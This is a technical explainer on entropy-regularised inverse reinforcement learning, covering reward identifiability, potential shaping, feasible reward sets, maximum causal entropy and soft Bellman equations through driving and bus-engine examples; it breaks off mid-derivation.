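# Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function from demonstrations without a known model

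## Why look for a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward (a number that scores each action in each situation) and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. The inverse problem starts with a record of choices made by a person or machine, called the demonstrator or expert, while doing something like driving a car or maintaining a fleet of buses. An algorithm then looks for a reward under which those choices were the best available. Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, the variant behind many current methods, assumes that the demonstrator also gains something from acting randomly, which reduces the number of rewards that fit.

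### States, policies and the value of a route

Both problems use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It also has a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier.

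A driver leaves home for the office each morning and can take either the side streets or the ring road. Each time step lasts ten minutes. The side streets always take one step. With probability 0.8 the ring road is clear and also takes one step, but with probability 0.2 she runs into a jam. For each step she spends in the jam, she has an even chance of reaching the office by the next step. Once she reaches the office, she stays there and nothing further counts.

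A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Home is the only place where this driver has a choice, so her policy comes down to one number, the probability of taking the side streets. The value of a policy π under a reward r is the expected discounted sum

J(r, π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

With γ = 0.9, a cost that falls one step later weighs nine tenths as much.

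This sum can be computed without tracking the order of events if one knows what share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. This share is the occupancy measure, μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ Pr(sₕ = s, aₕ = a), where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The value is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The shares by state for the driver's two pure policies are as follows.

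| Policy | Home | Clear ring road | Jam | Side streets | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ring road | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.795 |
| Always side streets | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.810 |

In an occupancy measure, the share of a state equals 1 − γ times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share that flows in from other pairs. The 0.090 for the side streets, for instance, is 0.9 times the 0.100 for home. These balance conditions are linear in μ, and so is the discounted reward, so choosing a policy becomes optimising over a convex set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) base their whole analysis in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on this reformulation.

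Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). In the driver example, the first feature is 1 for each step in a jam and the second is 1 for each step on side streets, and both are 0 otherwise. The feature expectation σ(π) is the expected discounted sum of φ under the policy π. It equals (0.327, 0) for the ring road and (0, 0.9) for the side streets. Since J(r, π) = w · σ(π), two policies with the same feature expectation have the same value for any weights.

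In the ordinary problem, somebody supplies w. If the penalty is 1 for a step in a jam and 0.2 for a step on side streets, the ring road is worth −0.327 and the side streets −0.18, so she should take the side streets. If the side-street penalty rises to 0.5, she should take the ring road. In the inverse problem, an observer sees her take the side streets every morning and infers that, if she dislikes both kinds of step and is choosing well, her penalty for a step in a jam is at least 2.75 times her penalty for a step on side streets.

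### Control laws, bus engines and machine learning

A control engineer normally chooses a performance index, a formula that penalises error and control effort, and computes the control law that minimises it. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse question of which quadratic indices a given control law minimises. He showed that for a linear system with constant coefficients, a single control variable and every state measurable, a stable law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

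A year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, explained the appeal of the inverse method. Designers were trying one index after another until the result looked good, so their real criterion was their own judgement, and they used the index to adjust the design. Obermayer and Muckler then applied the method to people, taking published equations for how human operators track a signal and computing the index that each operator would have been minimising. In the simplest case the equations reduce to a gain K and a decay rate a, and the weight on tracking error relative to control effort is K(K + 2a).

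For harder tasks some of the weights came out negative, which would mean the operator preferred error. Perhaps those operators were not optimal, but Obermayer and Muckler also pointed out that the true index need not be quadratic, and that the fitted equations might leave out something the operator was responding to. In one case a moderate response to one extra variable was enough to give an acceptable index. They called their data inconclusive, which seems right, and it is still difficult to tell these explanations apart.

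Economists have also worked on this problem. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or paid a large sum to replace it. The inner loop of Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm solves Zurcher's planning problem for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs to make the recorded decisions as likely as possible. Economists call this structural estimation, and the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* give inverse reinforcement learning as another name for it.

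Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two need the complete policy, one for a reward stored as a table over finitely many states and the other for a reward built from features. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is usually what an observer has. All three had to handle the large number of rewards that fit any one policy.

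### Copying the actions or recovering the task

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons people want the reward. The first is imitation, where the reward is used to get a machine to behave like the demonstrator. The second is to have a description of the task that people can read and reuse in a different environment.

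Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to imitate a demonstrator. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and needs no reward, planning or transition law. Its main weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error takes the learner to a state the demonstrator seldom visited, where the policy has little data and errs again. One remedy is to have the demonstrator label the states the learner reaches, but this requires a demonstrator who is still available. The book illustrates the alternative, learning a reward, with a robot crossing a city. A cloned policy that has learned to turn right at one junction has no guidance at a junction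 the demonstrator never visited, whereas a robot that has learned a preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs can plan a route through either.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They also used driving as an example, writing that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. At each round it finds the weights w, of length at most one, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then finds an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to some small ε. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies then has a feature expectation within ε of the demonstrator's, so its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's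 for any true weights of length at most one.

That argument does not require w to be the true weights. Abbeel and Ng state that the guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, and that the algorithm may never find the demonstrator's reward. In their highway simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. The weights mostly looked sensible, though the theory does not guarantee this. Collisions had a negative weight for the nice driver (−0.077) and a positive weight for the nasty one (+0.234).

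They also compared the method with direct copying on a 128 by 128 grid, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The inverse method nearly matched the demonstrator's performance with far fewer trajectories than the copying methods needed. The comparison slightly favours the inverse method, which used an exact planner with the true transition law, while the copying methods used only the recordings. Part of the advantage must come from that extra information, which an algorithm without the transition law has to get by sampling the environment.

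The case for reusing a reward rests on a belief that Abbeel and Ng attribute to the whole field, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy depends on both what the demonstrator wants and how the environment responds. Suppose the city widens the ring road and the chance of a jam drops from 0.2 to 0.05. A clone of the driver keeps taking the side streets. A planner with the costs 1 and 0.2 now values the ring road at −0.082 and the side streets at −0.18, so it switches, as the driver herself would if those were her costs. But we can infer from her old choices only that the ratio of the two costs was at least 2.75, and even after the widening, the side streets remain better for anyone whose ratio is above 11. Whether a recovered reward transfers therefore depends on which of the rewards that fit her behaviour the algorithm returns. Schlaginhaufen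 and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city can be used to train another car in another city.

### Optimality is an assumption about the demonstrator

Recordings of behaviour contain no rewards, so inferring a reward from them requires an assumption about how the two are related. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's policy π_E is optimal under her own reward. For a reward with weights w, this means w · σ(π_E) ≥ w · σ(π) for every policy π. Each policy she could have followed but didn't rules out any weights that would score it above π_E. Without this assumption, the recordings are compatible with any reward, since she might have been acting at random.

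The premise assumes more than competence. Most methods ascribe an MDP to the observed agent (Arora and Doshi, 2021), so the observer supplies the states, transition law and discount factor for the demonstrator. The choice of discount factor can change which behaviour is optimal. With γ = 0, the driver would have no preference between her routes, because every cost lies at least one step ahead, and Zurcher would have weighed the price of a new engine against only that month's costs. Rust compared γ = 0 with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and, according to *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All* (Ferrall, 2021), concluded that the data "clearly reject" γ = 0. An observer can therefore test some parts of the premise, but only by holding others fixed, as Rust did with the form of the cost function.

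Few authors require the demonstrator to be perfectly optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume a demonstrator who is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". This weaker assumption still does not cover people who err systematically.

### Minimising suboptimality

Exact optimality is also too strict as a target for an algorithm. The demonstrator may not be optimal for any reward in the class ℛ that the algorithm searches, as with the operators whose weights came out negative. And the observer has N demonstrations in place of the policy itself. Renard and colleagues, like others before them, therefore look for the reward that comes closest to making the demonstrator optimal:

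min over r in ℛ of [ max over π of J(r, π) − J(r, π_E) ].

The bracket is the demonstrator's suboptimality under r, which is the best policy's value under r minus the demonstrator's. The outer minimum selects the reward that makes this shortfall smallest. The shortfall is never negative, because the inner maximum includes the demonstrator's own policy, and it is zero exactly when she is optimal for r. If some reward in ℛ makes her optimal, the solutions are exactly the rewards that do, so the relaxation doesn't change the solution set. If none does, the problem still has a solution, and the remaining shortfall (the realisability error) measures how badly the class fits her.

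The formula describes a game between two players. One looks for the best policy under the current reward, which is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the other picks the reward to shrink the demonstrator's shortfall. With linear rewards, the shortfall is the maximum over π of w · (σ(π) − σ(π_E)). It depends on the demonstrations only through σ(π_E), which the observer can estimate by averaging the discounted feature sums over the N recorded trajectories.

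Suppose now that the driver takes the side streets on four mornings out of five and the ring road on the fifth. With penalties of 1 for the jam and 0.2 for the side streets, her suboptimality is 0.029, because she takes the worse route one morning in five. Raising the side-street penalty to 0.5 makes it 0.098. At 0.364 it is zero, because the two routes are equally good and any mixture of them is optimal, including one that reverses her proportions. It is also zero if every penalty is zero, but that reward fits any other driver just as well. Renard and colleagues rule out such answers by adding an entropy term to J, which gives each reward a single optimal policy.

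## Why does behaviour alone not determine the reward?

Even if an observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the transition law, and knows that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, a large set of rewards still fits that policy. Some of these rewards fit every other policy equally well.

### Rewards that fit everything

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrator, as the driver example showed. So does any constant reward c, since every policy then collects c/(1 − γ). Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that finding one reward that fits is therefore trivial.

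Scaling causes a milder ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by the same number, so penalties of 5 and 1 lead the driver to choose the same road as penalties of 1 and 0.2. Suboptimality scales in the same way, so if a demonstrator is never quite optimal, an algorithm that minimises her suboptimality can always improve its score by shrinking the reward towards zero, unless the class ℛ fixes a scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, though the constant reward also meets these requirements.

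A third kind of change, potential shaping, is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, for any function V of the states, called a potential, adding V(s) − γV(s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′ does not change which policies are optimal. (They write the potential with the opposite sign.) A simple example has two states with potentials 0 and 10, the actions "stay" and "move", γ = 0.9, and no other reward.

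| State | Action | Next state | V(s) − γV(s′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | move | 2 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

These numbers look like the tastes of someone who hates entering state 2 and is keen to leave it. But from state 2, staying for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving at once for state 1 and staying there also earns 10. From state 1, staying earns 0, while moving costs 9 and leads to a state worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same happens for any sequence of states, because the sum telescopes:

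Σₕ γʰ [V(sₕ) − γV(sₕ₊₁)] = V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + … = V(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and the last term shrinks to zero. All policies therefore earn the same return, V(s₀). Zero reward also gives all policies equal returns. Adding shaping to another reward raises every policy's value by the same amount, so each policy's suboptimality stays the same.

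Shaping can also move a penalty from one state to another. In the driver example, the penalties are 1 for sitting in a jam and 0.2 for driving on side streets. Suppose the jam has a potential of 1.82, the side streets 0.2 and every other state 0. Both penalties then vanish, and the driver instead incurs a penalty at home of 0.327 for choosing the ring road or 0.18 for choosing the side streets. This reward has no penalty for being in a jam, yet it produces the same choice. However, the ring road penalty depends on the 20% chance of a jam, so the reward would mislead a planner once the city widened the road and changed that chance.

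Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that potential shaping is the only change, apart from positive scaling, that is safe under every transition law. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many other changes are also safe when the transition law is fixed.

### The conditions for a reward to fit

Ng and Russell gave the conditions for a fixed transition law in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their reward R depends only on the state, and the demonstrator takes one action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, with a* as the label for her action in every state. If P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, the values of the states under her policy satisfy v = R + γP_{a*}v, which gives v = (I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R. Her policy is optimal exactly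 when no other action leads, on average, to better next states:

(P_{a*} − P_a)(I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is one linear inequality for each state and each action not taken. If they all hold strictly, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one. The reward R = 0 satisfies every one with equality. If the demonstrator goes to state 2 of the example and stays there, every inequality reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1), so she may like state 2, dislike state 1, or not care which state she is in.

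Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned the conditions into a formula for rewards that also depend on the action. A reward fits exactly when some potential V and some penalties ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 give

r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) · 1{π_E(a|s) = 0} + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 for actions the demonstrator never takes and 0 for the rest. V is her value function, and ζ(s, a) is how much she would lose by taking a once and then returning to her policy. With the potentials 0 and 10 and a penalty of 1 for leaving state 2, her reward is 9 for leaving and 1 for staying. Staying is still better, because after leaving she would get no further reward in state 1 and a reward of −9 for coming back.

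With S states, A actions and a deterministic policy, the formula leaves S potentials and S(A − 1) penalties to choose. These total SA, the number of entries in the reward, so knowing the whole policy does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. It only fixes the sign of each penalty. Under entropy regularisation, the policy also fixes the sizes of the penalties, leaving only the potentials free.

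### Choosing the widest margin

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that best separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. In each state they take the gap in value between her action and the next best one. They add up the gaps and subtract a charge λ for the total size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero in most states:

maximise Σₛ min_{a ≠ a*} [(P_{a*} − P_a)(I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

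subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max. This is a linear program, so standard software solves it quickly, and it normally returns something other than a constant.

But the solution depends heavily on the settings. In the two-state example, the gap is R(2) − R(1) in both states. If λ is below 2, the solution is −R_max in state 1 and R_max in state 2. If λ is above 2, the solution is zero again.

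The rule also assumes that the demonstrator's preferences are as strong as possible, but her behaviour gives no evidence of this. Suppose both of the driver's penalties must lie between 0 and 1. Her margin in favour of the side streets is 0.327 times the jam penalty minus 0.9 times the side-street penalty, which is largest when the jam penalty is 1 and the side-street penalty is 0. The rule would therefore assign a side-street penalty of 0 even to a driver who only just preferred the side streets, as if she had no objection to them.

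Even so, selecting a reward by a sensible rule works better than picking one arbitrarily. Metelli and colleagues compared four selection methods on 200 randomly generated MDPs, measuring how well the resulting policy performed under the true reward. A maximum-gap rule, Abbeel and Ng's method and a maximum-entropy method all improved faster with more samples than drawing a fitting reward at random. Random selection also improved, but had difficulty reaching near-zero error.

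### Estimating every reward that fits

The same authors proposed postponing the choice of reward and estimating the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. To estimate this set with the formula above, an observer needs to know which actions the demonstrator takes and what the transition law is. If the demonstrator is deterministic, seeing her action once in each state is enough to learn her policy. The transition law has to be estimated from environment samples, and an error in the estimate shifts a reward by at most γ|(P − P̂)V|, where P and P̂ average V over next states under the true and the estimated law. With a generative model (a simulator that starts from any chosen state and action), Metelli and colleagues needed on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples for accuracy ε when the environment stays the same.

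That guarantee covers one chosen reward from the true set and one from the estimated set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for more. They required every reward in the true set to have a neighbour within ε in the estimated set, and the reverse. Without the reverse condition, an algorithm could return all possible rewards and pass. They worked with tasks of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, and proved that any algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on some problem, at least on the order of

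(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

environment samples. The terms come from the problems they built to be hard:

- In one problem, every action leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except for one action that tilts the odds slightly. Ending up in the wrong state can cost about H, so the learner has to detect a tilt of about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² samples.
- The learner has to repeat this for each action in each state, which gives SA. If the transition law differs from step to step, there are H laws to learn and the power of H rises to three. If it doesn't, the power stays at two.
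- The log(1/δ) is the price of being more certain about which action is the odd one out.
- The extra S comes from a second problem, where each action makes some of the S next states slightly more likely and others slightly less. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S. The learner can't ignore any of them, because the feasible set contains rewards for every potential V and an error anywhere in the law matters for some V.

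With 100 states and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is only 4.6, so the extra S accounts for nearly all of the queries required, and the total grows with the square of the number of states. Sampling every action equally often in every state and at every step achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors, so cleverer sampling can't help much in the worst case. The bound counts only simulator queries and assumes the demonstrator's policy is known, so it doesn't cover how many demonstrations an observer needs.

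Restricting the rewards to reduce the ambiguity also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. Metelli and colleagues give an example with rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrator chooses an action that leads to state s⁺ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to s⁻, over an action with even odds. She must therefore value s⁺ at least as much as s⁻. If the estimated probability falls slightly below one half, the observer instead infers that she values s⁻ at least as much as s⁺. A true reward of 1 for s⁺ and −1 for s⁻ is then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, however small the estimation error. Requiring a minimum margin causes a similar problem, since the estimated set can be empty when the true set is not. Metelli and colleagues add that this is a limit of estimating the set through the transition law and does not prove that state-only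 rewards are unlearnable.

Simulators that can start from any state are rare outside software. Zhao and colleagues avoided the need for one by estimating the map from pairs (V, ζ) to rewards and measuring errors only over states that a policy reaches. The number of episodes they need is polynomial in the size of the MDP, provided the recorded data cover the states that matter. If the recordings miss part of the environment, the feasible set itself may be impossible to learn. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that instead finds the tightest subset and superset an observer can learn.

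Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator an upper limit on her suboptimality and keep only the rewards that respect all the limits. A new demonstrator is certain to rule out some rewards if her limit is small enough relative to the time she spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. However, someone has to supply the limits, and adding demonstrators never rules out the constant reward, because nobody is suboptimal under it.

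The feasible set is appealing because it contains the true reward, if the expert acts optimally, and doesn't depend on an arbitrary rule. But a planner needs a single reward, and Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the set carries over to a reward chosen from it by some rule.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider how to deal with the many rewards in the feasible set when there is no further information. Taking any of these rewards is optimistic. Guarding against the worst of them can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy with the lowest suboptimality averaged over the feasible set. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, this is the best policy for the average reward, the centroid.

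Averaging over an unbounded set of rewards requires bounding it first. The obvious choice, all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, gives some policies a larger share of the rewards than others, so it favours them before anyone has observed a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the value function and the losses from deviating, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share. After rescaling, the resulting centroid is 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there.

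Estimating the centroid requires only demonstrations, and not many. If the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and the recordings are long enough, log(n/δ)/p recordings recover the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of states she visits and p is the chance that a recording includes the rarest one. For example, if she visits 20 states and the rarest appears in one recording out of ten, 60 recordings are enough for 95% confidence. Planning with the centroid in the original environment also gives a policy that is optimal under her true reward.

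However, a reward of 1 for doing what she did is her policy written in another form. For the driver, it is 1 for choosing the side streets and 0 for choosing the ring road, whatever the chance of a jam. The effect appears in simulations by Lazzati and Metelli, who computed a centroid on a 10 by 10 grid and planned with it on a grid where the arrow actions move the agent the opposite way. The resulting policy tried to replay the demonstrated actions. Replaying them may be a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it gives up much of the reason for recovering a reward instead of cloning the policy.

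Probably no rule could do much better from the same evidence. As Metelli and colleagues observed in 2021, an optimal demonstrator shows that her action is best but not how much worse the others are. They mention that one could find out by watching her in several environments or by assuming that she sometimes takes worse actions, with probabilities that depend on the actions' values.

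## How does entropy regularisation make the problem well posed?

Entropy regularisation assumes that the demonstrator takes every action some of the time, and takes better actions more often. Her choice frequencies then show how much she prefers one action to another, which a perfectly optimal demonstrator's choices do not. Each reward has a single optimal policy, so zero reward no longer explains every demonstrator's behaviour. But potential shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the reward is unique only up to a function of the states.

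### Entropy and a single choice

The entropy of a probability distribution p over A actions is

ℋ(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log A, when all actions are equally likely. For two actions the maximum is 0.693, and an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.500.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

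KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ).

The divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative, is zero only if p and q are the same, and is infinite if p gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under q. If u is the uniform distribution over the A actions, then ℋ(p) = log A − KL(p‖u). Rewarding entropy is therefore equivalent to penalising divergence from the uniform distribution.

Suppose someone faces a single choice among actions with values x(a), and picks the distribution p that maximises expected value plus τ times entropy. The number τ > 0 is the temperature. To find the best p, define the "softmax" distribution q(a) = exp(x(a)/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(x(a)/τ) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives x(a) = τ log q(a) + τ log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

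Σₐ p(a) x(a) + τ ℋ(p) = τ log Z − τ KL(p‖q).

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = q. So q is the unique best distribution, and the best attainable value is τ log Z. This value is a smoothed maximum, which is at least the largest x(a) and exceeds it by at most τ log A.

### The soft Bellman equations

In an MDP the demonstrator collects the entropy bonus at every step, so her objective is

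J_τ(r, π) = E[ Σₕ γʰ ( r(sₕ, aₕ) + τ ℋ(π(·|sₕ)) ) ].

Let V(s) be the most she can attain from state s, and let Q(s, a) be what she attains by taking action a first and continuing as well as possible. In each state she faces the single choice above, with Q(s, a) in the place of x(a). This gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ ).

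The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with a smoothed maximum. The third line is the soft-optimal policy.

The equations have exactly one solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the standard proof. If two guesses at Q differ by at most d, applying the equations once leaves them at most γd apart. Repeating this from any starting point leads to the same Q, and with γ = 0.9 the error falls about tenfold every 22 iterations. This Q determines a single V and a single policy, so policies can no longer tie for optimal.

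The driver chooses only at home, so entropy matters only there. The earlier penalties of 1 for the jam and 0.2 for the side streets make the side streets better by 0.147. At τ = 1 she takes them on 54% of mornings, and at τ = 0.1 on 81%. As τ shrinks to zero, the share approaches 100%. If she takes them on 80% of mornings, those penalties reproduce that share at τ = 0.106.

A constant reward makes all actions equally valuable, if every state offers the same number of them, so the soft-optimal policy chooses uniformly. (If some states offer more actions than others, the entropy bonus draws the policy towards them.) A constant reward therefore fits only a demonstrator who chooses as if at random. To see how badly it fits anyone else, apply the single-choice identity in each state along a trajectory and add up the results:

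max over π of J_τ(r, π) − J_τ(r, π_E) = τ E[ Σₕ γʰ KL( π_E(·|sₕ) ‖ π_r(·|sₕ) ) ],

where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r and the expectation follows the demonstrator. Her suboptimality is thus τ times the discounted KL divergence between what she does and what the reward predicts. For the driver with her 80/20 split, zero reward leaves a suboptimality of 0.193τ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version in 2024 that covers other regularisers, with a different divergence for each. Minimising suboptimality therefore means finding the reward whose predictions are closest to her behaviour, which is also the aim of maximum likelihood.

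### Maximum entropy over paths and over actions

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) brought the method into inverse reinforcement learning from statistics. They started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's feature expectation, not from a demonstrator who enjoys randomness. Many distributions over whole paths match that expectation. Of these, they chose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that any other would imply preferences for which the data give no evidence. If transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(its total reward), so equally good paths are equally likely.

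Earlier probabilistic models applied a softmax to each action separately, using the value of the best path that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues compare this with their own model, which assigns probabilities to whole paths, on an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The action-level model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equations also give each route a third. At τ = 1, the soft value of the fork where the two routes split is ln 2 higher than that of a single road, so the shared stretch is twice as likely to be chosen as the separate route.

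The method was tested on 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, its predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are small but statistically significant.

Road networks are nearly deterministic, but the method has trouble when transitions are random. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness had little effect on behaviour, and weighted each path by exp(reward) times the probabilities of its transitions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example where this fails. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long safe route, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The shortcut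 has an expected value of −49.5, but the formula scores it at ln(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 0.31. The good outcome dominates the sum, so the score is almost the same as if the agent could choose that outcome and lose only ln 2 from its reward. The safe route reaches the goal one step later, so its score is γ, and for γ below 0.31 the formula makes the shortcut more likely than the safe route.

The cause is the choice of which entropy to maximise. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into the entropy of the transitions and the entropy of the actions given what the agent has seen so far. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, even though the agent controls only the entropy of the actions. Cao and colleagues also find that, when transitions are random, fitting a formula of this kind recovers the demonstrator's true reward only if, at any given time, every state has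 the same value to her.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed the fault by maximising only the second part, the causal entropy. "Causal" means that each action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones. In discounted form, causal entropy is the expected sum of γʰ ℋ(π(·|sₕ)), which is the bonus in J_τ. When transitions are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero, so the 2008 and 2010 methods agree.

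The reward enters this version as a set of prices. To maximise causal entropy subject to σ(π) = σ(π_E), attach a multiplier to each feature and collect the multipliers in a vector w. The problem becomes

min over w of max over π of [ w · σ(π) + causal entropy of π − w · σ(π_E) ].

This is the game between a policy player and a reward player from the opening section, with entropy added and τ = 1. The multipliers are the reward weights, so an observer can use the same algorithm without believing that the demonstrator values entropy. Ziebart and colleagues justified this use in 2010 by proving a guarantee about prediction. Suppose the observer knows only the transition law and the demonstrator's feature expectation, and incurs a loss of −log of the probability it gave to each action she takes. The maximum causal entropy policy then has the lowest worst-case loss over all demonstrators with that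 feature expectation. This guarantee concerns predictions of her actions and does not establish that w is what she wants.

They also tried the method on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy recordings of hovering. No cost function in their class made the recordings optimal, and a maximum-margin method produced a poor controller. The controller built from the causal-entropy cost did at least as well as the recordings under the true cost, which their theory guarantees for quadratic costs. The causal principle is still in use. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large numbers of players.

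### The same choices from hidden reasons

Economists reached the same formulas from a different account of the demonstrator. In a dynamic discrete-choice model such as Rust's, Harold Zurcher always does what is best for him, but he knows things the analyst doesn't, such as whether a mechanic is off sick or an engine sounds odd. The model represents this knowledge by adding a random shock to the value of each action in each period, which Zurcher sees before he chooses. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) of scale τ, the probability that Zurcher chooses action a is exactly the softmax of Q(s, a)/τ.

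The two models also have the same continuation values. The maximum of several Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, and if the shocks have mean zero, its mean is τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), the same smoothed maximum as before. Kang proves that the two models share the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of data from the demonstrator. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that both reduce to the multinomial logit, a standard model of one-off choices, when γ = 0.

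The two models explain differently why the driver takes the ring road on the fifth morning. Gleave and Toyer treat such choices as random mistakes. Under the Gumbel model, the ring road was the better route that morning, for a reason missing from the records. If her penalties are 1 and 0.2, the shock to each route has a standard deviation of 0.136, nearly as large as the average gap of 0.147 between the routes. A navigation system that always sent her down the side streets would help her if such choices are mistakes, but would sometimes make her worse off if the Gumbel model is right.

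### Reading the reward off the policy

The soft-optimal policy gives τ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

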